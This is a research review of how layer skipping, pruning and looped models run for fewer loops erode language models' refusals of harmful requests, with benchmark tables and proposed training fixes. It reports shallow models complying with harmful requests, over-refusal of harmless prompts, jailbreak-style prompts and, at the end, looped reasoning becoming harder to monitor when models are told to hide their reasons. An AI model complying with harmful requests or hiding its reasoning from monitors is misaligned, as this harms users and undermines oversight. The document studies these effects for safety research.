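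The clearest evidence comes from FlexiDepth, which keeps 93% of the full model's maths score and rarely repeats itself, but gives five times as many harmful answers (the percentages are consistent with 40 of 96 requests, against 8 for the full model). Its first 16 layers always run in full, so the loss of refusals must come from the second half of the network. An early classifier could still make the decision to refuse, but the later layers would then be needed to turn that decision into a refusal.

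The fivefold rise overstates the change in one respect, because part of it reflects a general shift towards answering. FlexiDepth also refused fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 5.5% against 21.9% for the full model. If every response to a harmful request that WildGuard did not classify as harmful was a refusal, the refusal gap fell from about 0.70 to 0.53. FlexiDepth would then have kept 76% of the gap, which is still less than it kept of its maths score. The effect also depends on the kind of request, as harmful answers rose only from 0.32% to 1.60% on StrongREJECT, whose requests are more direct.

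A version of Qwen2.5 7B that skips whole layers changed much more. It gave harmful answers to 81.13% of the requests in HarmBench, another test set, compared with 4.40% for the original model. It repeated itself in only 2.08% of its WildJailbreak answers and solved slightly more maths problems than the original. But Li and Harris did not test this version with all its layers in place, so the training that taught it to skip layers may have removed the refusals.

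### Restoring layers for the prompt or for the answer

Li and Harris also used FlexiDepth to test when a chat model's refusal is determined, by restoring the skipped layers during prefill only, decoding only, or both.

| Layers restored | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| In prefill | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
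| In decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| In both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

On WildJailbreak, restoring the layers only during prefill gave 94% of the improvement from restoring them in both phases, while restoring them only during decoding gave 15%. The first row may come from a different sample, since none of the other three WildJailbreak rates corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 96. The difference between prefill and decoding doesn't depend on that row.

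This supports the view that an ordinary chat model determines most of its refusals of harmful requests before it starts to write. However, restoring layers in prefill may have helped partly because it restored the first word of the refusal, and a weakened model can continue a refusal from there, much as base models did in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

The model refused 27.6% of the harmless questions when it used every layer to process the prompt but not to generate the answer. This was almost four times as many as when it used every layer for both. Computation during the answer can evidently still determine whether the model refuses, even after a full prefill.

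In a separate test, Li and Harris restored one layer at a time, starting from a harmful-answer rate of 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 in prefill lowered the rate to 21.9%. Layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and layer 32 left it at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 in decoding alone also left the rate unchanged. The published rates would fit a sample of 32 requests, with 16 harmful answers at the start and 7 after restoring layer 18 or 20, so only differences about as large as that drop are informative.

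Restoring some layers increased harmful answers. Zong and colleagues similarly found that adding safety-trained blocks can reduce refusals. The number of layers a model runs is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse. Layers 18 and 20 are 56% and 63% of the way through the network, beyond the band of safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. But FlexiDepth never skips layers 1 to 16, so the test could not have detected a contribution from those safety layers.

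### A router trained on refusals

Since layers differ so much in their effect, Li and Harris trained a router to run the ones that matter for a safe answer. Their system, SafeDepth, can skip any of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. Where it skips layer $\ell$, the small network trained to imitate that layer computes the next hidden state:

$$\tilde h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big).$$

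Here LN rescales the hidden state, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses it into a shorter vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result to full size. The router uses the hidden state, the layer number and the phase to compute one score for running the layer and another for skipping it. It then chooses the option with the higher score.

The router's training has two stages. The first rewards accurate predictions, agreement with the full model and using few layers, but doesn't consider safety. The second uses requests that receive harmful answers. For each request, the system changes the router's decision at one layer for every prompt token, in either direction, and generates the answer again. If the new answer is safe, the system searches for the individual tokens where the change matters. Some requests need several changes at once, so the system keeps all of them.

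The router learns from these searches by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{G\in P_i} e^{S_i(G)}}{\sum_{G\in C_i} e^{S_i(G)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $C_i$ contains every change tested on request $i$, $P_i$ contains those that made its answer safe, and $S_i(G)$ is the router's score for change $G$. The expression is small when the successful changes have much higher scores than the others. A further term preserves useful answers to harmless requests.

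SafeDepth gave harmful answers to 30.21% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 41.67% for FlexiDepth, 31.25% for DiffSkip (a difference of one request) and 8.33% for the full model. It did better on HarmBench, where its rate was 5.72%, compared with 11.95% for both FlexiDepth and DiffSkip and 3.77% for the full model. It also refused only 4.0% of the harmless XSTest questions. Without the second stage of training, it gave harmful answers to 46.8% of the WildJailbreak requests and refused 15.2% of the XSTest questions, although the WildJailbreak figures may again come from different samples. Leaving out that stage barely changed the maths score.

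Skipping layers doesn't always save computation. SafeDepth needed about 30% less computation than the full model for maths problems but 35% more for WildJailbreak requests, because its answers there were twice as long on average. A refusal is usually short, so a model that refuses less often generates more text.

### The ordinary-model control

Azizi and colleagues removed layers from ordinary models as a control for their work on looped ones, and found nearly the opposite. When they cut the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B to half its depth, it solved one of 120 maths problems. An automatic judge and a check for common refusal openings together counted 94% of its answers to harmful prompts as refusals, but also 98% of its answers to harmless ones, which gives a refusal gap of −0.046. Harmful compliance fell slightly, from 8.9% to 6.2%, so on these figures the shortened model is no more dangerous than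 the full one, although it is useless.

Removing half the layers is a drastic cut, so the team also tried removing between one and ten layers from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows the share of answers to harmful prompts that passed the team's filter for repetitive text, the refusal gap among the answers that passed, and the share of maths problems the models solved.

| Layers kept | Qwen3: passed | Qwen3: gap | Qwen3: maths | Qwen2.5: passed | Qwen2.5: gap | Qwen2.5: maths |
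|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (all) | 0.996 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.667 |
| 27 | 0.981 | 0.731 | 0.633 | 0.723 | 0.437 | 0.342 |
| 26 | 0.350 | 0.670 | 0.458 | 0.442 | 0.394 | 0.142 |
| 24 | 0.142 | 0.443 | 0.058 | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.025 |
| 22 | 0.077 | 0.636 | 0.017 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.227 | −0.028 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 18 | 0.446 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 | none | 0.000 |

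With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 0.894 of its refusal gap and 0.625 of its maths score, a difference of 0.269 (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.468). For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference was similar (0.297) with one layer removed. Azizi and colleagues conclude that an ordinary model loses refusal last.

The comparison probably favours refusal, though. The refusal gap covers only answers that passed the filter, while the maths score covers every problem. With two layers missing, only 35% of Qwen3's answers to harmful prompts passed. Refusals may also pass more easily than long answers because they are short and have less room to become repetitive. With only one layer missing, 98% of Qwen3's answers passed, so this problem largely disappears. The model kept 0.975 of its refusal gap and 0.864 of its maths score, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, running from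 −0.074 to 0.286.

One of the team's measurements compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a sentence that starts to comply and to a fixed refusal, so it needs no generated text or judge. The full Qwen3-1.7B gave the higher probability to the complying sentence on 2.5% of harmful prompts, and this rose to 81.5% with a quarter of its layers removed. On harmless prompts, the figure rose only from 28% to 50%. By this measure, refusal disappears early. But a model that can no longer write sensible text may give both sentences a tiny probability, and which one is higher is then weak evidence of what it would write.

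### How judges label broken text

The cut-down Qwen3-1.7B and the ShortGPT version of Llama 3 8B each have three quarters of their original layers, and both solve almost no maths problems. Yet the judge classified 96.5% of Qwen3's filtered answers to harmful prompts as refusals, while WildGuard classified 60.42% of ShortGPT's answers as harmful.

Taken literally, ShortGPT's results mean that the model refused harmful requests less often than harmless ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 46.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, but it can have refused at most 39.6% of harmful requests if 60.42% of its answers to them were harmful. A simpler explanation is that WildGuard had to label repetitive text that was neither a refusal nor real help.

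Azizi and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error. A looped model run for one loop responded to a question about evading plagiarism detection by repeating the word "bypassing" and then one short fragment almost 200 times. The judge labelled the answer harmful, though it contained nothing usable. Qwen3-1.7B with seven of its 28 layers produced long strings of letters that formed no words, and the judge labelled them a refusal. A second, larger judge agreed with the first on 98.8% of the answers from the full version of that looped model, but on only 82.7% of its answers after one loop.

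The team's filter for repeated words and three-word sequences is meant to remove such text. For example, two of the four three-word sequences in "the card the card the card" are repeats, and the filter allows at most a quarter. The team chose the filter's limits using answers from full-depth models, and 92% to 100% of those answers pass.

The filter can raise or lower a result. In the looped model Ouro-1.4B at one loop, it lowers harmful compliance from 35% to 27%. In Qwen3-1.7B with four layers removed, it raises harmful compliance from 10% to 27%, because only 37 of 260 answers remain and ten of them count as harmful. With seven layers removed, it increases the refusal gap from 0.18 to 0.41.

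The check detects repetition but not nonsense. The plagiarism answer failed because 65% of its three-word sequences were repeats, but the strings of letters scored zero for both kinds of repetition and passed. At half depth, 93.5% of Qwen3's answers passed even though the model could do almost no maths. The refusal rates above 90% at that depth were therefore probably measured on gibberish.

Repetition doesn't always make an answer useless either. DiffSkip got stuck in repetition on 94.92% of maths problems but still solved 63.28% of them, so it presumably gave the right answer and then failed to stop. A harmful answer that ends in repetition could still be dangerous, but a filter that looks at the whole text might discard it.

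Much of the conflict between results disappears when models that no longer write coherent text are excluded. Deleting layers without any other change soon makes a model's text incoherent, which leaves little behaviour to judge. Because FlexiDepth is trained to skip layers, it stays fluent enough for a loss of refusals to be noticeable. It is also a counterexample to the idea that ordinary models lose their other abilities before they stop refusing.

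### Pruning and retraining small models

Phrase matching counts any text without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, even gibberish, so it makes the opposite error from the judge that labelled gibberish a refusal. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used phrase matching on four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the hidden state, then deleted the 12.5% to 25% of layers that changed it least. The models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe XSTest prompts before the deletion and 29% to 51% after it.

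The paper's safety score averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, $R_u$, and the rate of answering harmless ones, $1 - R_h$. A model that ignores the prompt scores 0.5, and

$$\frac{R_u + (1 - R_h)}{2} - 0.5 = \frac{R_u - R_h}{2}.$$

The score therefore exceeds chance by half the refusal gap, so a model that keeps a given share of this excess keeps the same share of the gap.

| Model | Layers removed | Share of refusal gap kept | Share of maths score kept |
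|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

All four models kept more of their refusal gap than of their maths score, as in Azizi and colleagues' control. No filter removed broken answers this time, so filtering can't explain the difference. Maths is a hard test, though, because one wrong step ruins a solution, while a refusal needs only a few standard words. Three of the models kept slightly more of their score for following simple formatting instructions than of their refusal gap, and Qwen kept less. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers that replaced refusals were harmful.

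They then retrained the shortened models on one million tokens of text written by the full models, including replies to harmful requests. With equal amounts of each kind of training data, the safety score returned to 96% to 104% of its original value, while the maths score recovered to only 15% to 38%. So after retraining, these models can refuse about as well with an eighth to a quarter of their layers missing, even though those layers contributed to refusal in the original network.

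Which prompts the models learn to refuse depends on the retraining data. The full Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with equal amounts of each kind of data largely reproduced this pattern. Retraining on a mixture without the safety data left the model refusing only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, yet its safety score was almost the same as the full model's.

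### Pruning that protects refusals

Developers can also try to preserve refusals when they choose what to remove. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when removing channels (individual entries in the vectors inside a layer) instead of whole layers. The method leaves the first six and last three layers untouched.

The system records how active each channel is on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. For a new prompt, it runs a small sample of the hidden states a few layers ahead and checks which of the two recorded patterns the activity resembles more. If the prompt looks harmful, the system keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and prunes only among the rest. Otherwise, it removes the channels that seem least important.

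With 30% of its channels removed, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of the test prompts under this method, 38% under the same pruning method without the protection, and 32% with random pruning. Agreement with the unpruned model is a better measure, because more refusals could simply mean more over-refusal. The paper's table shows agreement of 74% with the protection and 62% without it, though the text gives a lower figure for the unprotected version. The method also prevented a rise in toxic language at moderate levels of pruning. At high levels toxicity fell, which Patel and colleagues suggest may reflect flatter, less coherent text rather than greater safety.

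Removing certain weights can increase refusals. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), selective pruning raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. The model's predictions on unsafe prompts suggested that it understood them as well as before. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that pruning weights involved in harmful answers raised the refusal rate in models with safety training but lowered it in models without it.

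## Whether looped models still refuse when run for fewer loops

Deleting layers from an ordinary model soon ruins its writing, which makes it hard to tell whether refusal needs more depth than other abilities. Looped models allow a better test because they still use all their parameters when run for fewer loops, and their answers are often fluent. Azizi and colleagues found that two small Ouro models lost much of their refusal behaviour at half depth while still solving most of the school maths problems they could solve at full depth. The evidence is weaker for a larger Ouro model, and performance on harder tasks falls more than refusal does.

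### How Ouro and Huginn work

Each loop of a looped model applies the same function $f$ to the current hidden state $h_k$ and the input $x$, so that $h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$. The output head predicts the next word from the hidden state after the last loop.

In Ouro, $f$ is the model's entire stack of layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 24 layers and a 2.6-billion-parameter model with 48, so four loops amount to 96 or 192 layer computations per token. Each has a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra training in reasoning. The prompt enters only at the first loop, so later loops depend on $x$ only through the hidden state. *Solve the Loop* (2026) contrasts this with models that feed the prompt in at every loop.

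Ouro can write text after one loop because its developers trained the output head to predict the next word after every loop. Ordinary models are not trained to do this at their intermediate layers. However, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) left out two-loop settings because the Thinking models repeated themselves too often on some hard tasks.

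*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats only its middle layers. Huginn has two entry layers, four repeated layers and two exit layers, according to *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). The repeated layers start from a random vector and receive the processed prompt at every loop. With $r$ loops, each token passes through $2 + 4r + 2$ layers, which is 132 at the usual 32 loops, 20 at four loops and 8 at one.

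### Safety and maths at each depth

Azizi and colleagues tested the models on 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. Half of the harmless prompts cover the same topics as harmful ones, so topic alone doesn't distinguish the two. They also gave each model 120 school maths problems.

They measured refusal in four ways. In the plain test, the model writes an answer of up to 512 tokens. Reasoning models may use all 512 tokens before answering, so a second test ends the reasoning early and scores only the answer. A third cuts each prompt's answers to the same length at every depth. The fourth generates no text and compares the probabilities of a complying sentence and a refusal, as in the team's tests on Qwen3-1.7B.

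The table shows the results of the plain test, after a filter for repetitive text.

| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.264 | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 0.565 | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| | 4 | 0.737 | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 4 | 0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
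| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.463 | 34.4% | 51.7% |
| | 2 | 0.801 | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 4 | 0.834 | 3.5% | 80.0% |

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 83 of the 120 maths problems at two loops and 93 at full depth. It gave real help with 53 of 258 harmful requests at two loops and 10 of 260 at full depth. Nearly all its answers passed the filter, so broken text can't explain the change. An operator who halved the loops to save money and checked only the maths score would probably not notice how much less safe the model had become.

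The larger model lost very little at two loops. It clearly became less safe only at one loop, where it solved only about half of the maths problems.

The three tests that use generated text gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other at two or more loops, but differed by up to 0.156 at one loop. A second, larger judge rated fewer answers as harmful, but the pattern was similar. By its ratings, harmful compliance for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was 16.3% with two loops and 2.7% with four.

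The test without generated text supports the finding less consistently across models. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence a higher probability than the refusal on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and on 77.0% at one loop, while the share on harmless prompts hardly changed. In Ouro-1.4B, the complying sentence became more probable relative to the refusal on harmful prompts, but the share of prompts on which it was more probable than the refusal did not rise. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect specific to harmful prompts.

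### Whether refusal falls faster than other abilities

To compare refusal with maths, Azizi and colleagues divided each one-loop score by its value at full depth. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths score, so refusal fell significantly faster (difference −0.237, 95% confidence interval −0.430 to −0.046). The differences for the other two models, Ouro-1.4B (−0.194) and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (−0.090), were also negative, but both intervals include zero.

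The choice of task matters as much as the sample size. Zhu and colleagues tested the same Thinking model at each depth on much harder problems. The next table shows their scores and those of Azizi and colleagues, each as a share of the score at four loops. For the harm probe, the share is calculated after subtracting 0.5 from each AUC.

| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Kept at one loop | Kept at two loops |
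|---|---|---|
| Detection of harm by a probe | 96% | 100% |
| School maths | 40% | 89% |
| Refusal gap | 16% | 78% |
| Olympiad-level science and maths problems | 3% | 83% |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 4% | 70% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1% | 54% |

At one loop, the model kept a larger share of its refusal gap than of any of the three harder abilities. At two loops, it kept a larger share than of two of the three. The two teams generated answers differently, so small differences mean little, but this can't explain a collapse as large as the one on hard problems at one loop. Refusal in this model seems to need more depth than school maths and less than competition maths. As with the pruned models, this may be partly because one wrong step easily ruins a long solution.

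Recognising harm takes the least depth. After one loop, a probe on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four. This agrees with the evidence from ordinary models that recognition comes before refusal. But one loop of Ouro is a full stack of 24 layers, about as many as some complete ordinary models have, so the result doesn't show that harm is readable in the first few layers, or that refusal in an ordinary model needs more than one stack. Azizi and colleagues also probed the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B after seven of its 28 layers, and the AUC was only 0.878.

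### Other tests of the same models

Zhu and colleagues had already found when they released Ouro that the models' answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts, became less harmful as the number of loops rose from one to eight. They had trained the final models with only four loops, and beyond four, scores on general knowledge began to fall even as safety kept improving. But the test included no harmless prompts, so a model that refused more of everything would also have looked safer.

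A separate team later found a less regular pattern. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested the two base models on plain requests from four sets of harmful prompts. The table compares their rates of harmful answers with those from Azizi and colleagues' equal-length test, which included both base models but not Ouro-2.6B at four loops.

| Loops | Ouro-1.4B, Azizi and colleagues | Ouro-1.4B, Wang, Qi and colleagues | Ouro-2.6B, Azizi and colleagues | Ouro-2.6B, Wang, Qi and colleagues |
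|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 25.9% | 36.1% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 39.3% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 26.9% | 11.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | not tested | 28.3% |

Both teams found that Ouro-2.6B was least safe at one loop and much safer at two. Their results differ for Ouro-1.4B, which the later team found about as safe at one loop as at four, and least safe at two. Different prompts and judges may explain this. The later team instructed its classifier not to count vague or very short answers as harmful, and a small model is probably vaguest at one loop.

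More loops also don't protect against every kind of prompt. When Wang, Qi and colleagues used prompts designed to get around refusals, both released models gave more harmful answers at four loops than at one.

### A refusal direction that has not settled

The model can represent harm after one loop, but it refuses less at that point. Azizi and colleagues suggest that this is because the information isn't yet in the form that produces a refusal. They calculated the refusal direction after each loop and measured its cosine similarity to the direction at full depth.

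| Model | After 1 loop | After 2 loops | After 3 loops | Refusal gap kept at one loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.412 | 0.801 | 0.982 | 36% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.486 | 0.910 | 0.989 | 16% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.842 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 56% |

A cosine of 0.486 corresponds to an angle of 61 degrees. After one loop of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a newly fitted probe can detect harm using whatever direction represents it, but the full-depth refusal direction separates the same prompts less well, with an AUC of 0.887 instead of 0.967. By the third loop, the direction has almost stopped changing. Intervening on the refusal direction changed how often the models refused, which suggests that the direction helps produce refusals, although the effect varied widely between models.

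Azizi and colleagues argue that models whose direction settles earlier keep more of their refusal when run for fewer loops. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking fits this explanation, but the two smaller models don't, because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking had the slightly more settled direction of the two and lost more of its refusal gap. Three models are too few to establish much either way.

The change may not be specific to refusal either. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that Ouro's third and fourth loops have nearly the same average effect on the hidden state, while the earlier loops differ more. Many directions may therefore rotate in the early loops. Tracking the direction for an unrelated property, such as the language of the prompt, would show whether the refusal direction settles unusually late.

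Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They plotted the main directions of variation in Ouro-1.4B's hidden states and found that harmful and harmless prompts moved apart as the number of loops increased. Prompts that led to unsafe answers mostly lay near the boundary between the two groups, which led them to suggest that the model has trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones when run for few loops. The two findings are compatible, because after one loop the difference may be large enough for a probe to detect but too small, compared with other differences between prompts, to appear clearly in such a plot.

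### Exit gates and depth per request

Ouro can also choose its own depth. After each loop $t$, a small component called an exit gate computes a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping from the hidden state. The model stops at the first loop where the cumulative probability

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-\lambda_j)$$

reaches a threshold set by the operator. If $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, for example, the cumulative probability is 0.2 after one loop and $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ after two. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after the second loop.

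The gate first learns together with the rest of the model. Its developers then freeze the model and train the gate to continue when another loop would improve the prediction of the next word. If $I$ is the reduction in prediction error from that loop, the target probability of continuing is

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big),$$

so an improvement of 0.05 gives a target of about 0.90. Nothing in this training rewards extra loops for a request that the model ought to refuse.

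The gate stopped harmful and harmless prompts after almost the same number of loops. At the setting that exits earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking used an average of 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference never exceeded 0.058 loops in any model or setting. The gate may be insensitive more generally, since *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that Ouro's average exit probability hardly changed even when noise disturbed the hidden states.

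Azizi and colleagues conclude that the gate doesn't solve the problem, but with an average of 1.85 loops, Ouro-1.4B had a refusal gap of 0.703 before filtering, almost the same as the 0.712 at full depth. A fixed depth with the same amount of computation would give about 0.466. The gate may have distributed loops well across individual prompts or words, even though it didn't give more loops to harmful prompts as a group. The Thinking models showed no comparable benefit.

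The team also simulated choosing a depth for each request. If the lowest depth that gave the right response to each prompt were known in advance, Ouro-1.4B would reach a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of only 1.52 loops. This ideal rule has an unfair advantage, though, because it selects from four attempts at every prompt, and some of the successes it selects may be accidental.

A more realistic rule would use one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones. Even with perfect labels, this did little better than a single depth for everything, and sometimes did worse, probably because both kinds of prompt need the extra loops. Ouro-1.4B refused 40.0% of harmless prompts at one loop and 15.1% at two, so saving computation on harmless prompts increases over-refusal.

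### Training at randomly chosen depths

Standard safety training corrects only the answer at the last loop, so it needn't produce refusals at earlier ones. Azizi and colleagues therefore trained Ouro-1.4B on the same data in three ways. The data consisted of 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems. The standard method minimises the prediction error at the last loop. A second method averages the error over all loops, weighted by the exit gate's probabilities. The third picks one of the four loops at random for each example and minimises the error there. If $L_r$ is the error after $r$ loops, the third method minimises on average

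$$\frac{1}{4}\,(L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4).$$

The table gives the results at one loop, with the refusal gap at full depth for comparison.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Maths problems solved | Refusal gap at four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 43.3% | 0.737 |
| Last loop only | 98.3% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 31.7% | 0.741 |
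| Weighted by exit gate | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.066 | 31.7% | 0.737 |
| Random loop | 98.4% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 30.0% | 0.797 |

All three methods reduced harmful compliance at one loop from 27.0% to below 1%. The standard method did so by making the model refuse nearly every prompt. The model trained at random depths distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better, but it still refused 58.5% of the harmless ones, more than the released model did. It also solved fewer maths problems at one loop. Adding 700 harmless examples to the training data reduced this over-refusal only slightly.

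The results at two loops are more useful in practice. The refusal gap was 0.701 after training at random depths, compared with 0.539 after standard training and 0.565 in the released model. The model trained at random depths refused 27.5% of harmless prompts and solved 66.7% of the maths problems, close to the released model's 70.0%.

Across three runs, the one-loop refusal gap was always larger with random-depth training (0.371 to 0.520) than with standard training (0.024 to 0.118). The average maths score at full depth was 75.0% with random-depth training and 78.3% in the released model. This is a difference of four problems in 120, so any loss of ability at full depth appears to be small.

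Wang, Qi and colleagues found no benefit from a similar idea. They used preference training, which makes a model assign more probability to the better of two answers, and averaged the training error over all four loops. Ouro-1.4B then gave harmful answers to 19.6% of plain requests, averaged over the four depths, compared with 17.7% when they trained only the last loop. Picking a random loop and averaging over all loops have the same expected effect on the parameters, so the sampling can't explain why the teams' results differ. But the teams also used different training data and measures. Azizi and colleagues found an advantage only in refusals of harmless prompts, and Wang, Qi and colleagues don't report these refusals for their averaged method.

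Their solution, SafeBridge, gives the second, third and fourth loops a few parameters of their own, about 0.02% of the model. It also passes the hidden state after the second loop directly to later loops, and trains on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. This reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 29.1% to 3.9% in Ouro-1.4B and from 30.2% to 5.0% in Ouro-2.6B. At one loop, which the method doesn't train directly, the rates were still 15.0% and 16.7%. Over-refusal also still varied with the number of loops, and Ouro-1.4B refused 51.6% of harmless XSTest prompts at two loops but 6.0% at four.

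### Huginn and larger models

The released version of Huginn refuses too little for a drop in refusals to be easy to measure. At 32 loops, its refusal gap is 0.333 and its harmful compliance is 45.5%. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave it safety training first.

| Loops | Last-loop training: refusal gap | Last-loop training: harmful compliance | Random-loop training: refusal gap | Random-loop training: harmful compliance |
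|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.194 | 19.4% | 0.003 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.453 | 19.4% | 0.379 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 0.523 | 4.0% | 0.458 | 2.7% |
| 32 | 0.570 | 3.1% | 0.532 | 1.9% |

With standard training, Huginn complied with harmful requests six times as often at four loops as at the usual 32, which supports the finding from Ouro. But at eight loops it complied hardly more often than at 32. Huginn therefore needs far fewer than 32 loops to refuse, at least on these prompts.

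Training at random depths made Huginn less likely to help with harmful requests at shallow settings, and kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every setting. But it did not consistently improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At one loop, the model refused both at almost the same rate, and from four loops up, its refusal gap was smaller than after standard training.

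None of these models has more than 3.5 billion parameters, but much larger models may already use looping. Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which raised concern that some of its reasoning no longer appears in words. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested the small looped models available and found no evidence that their written reasoning is systematically harder to monitor than that of comparable ordinary models. Extra loops did make it harder to monitor on some tasks when the prompt told the model to hide its reasons.
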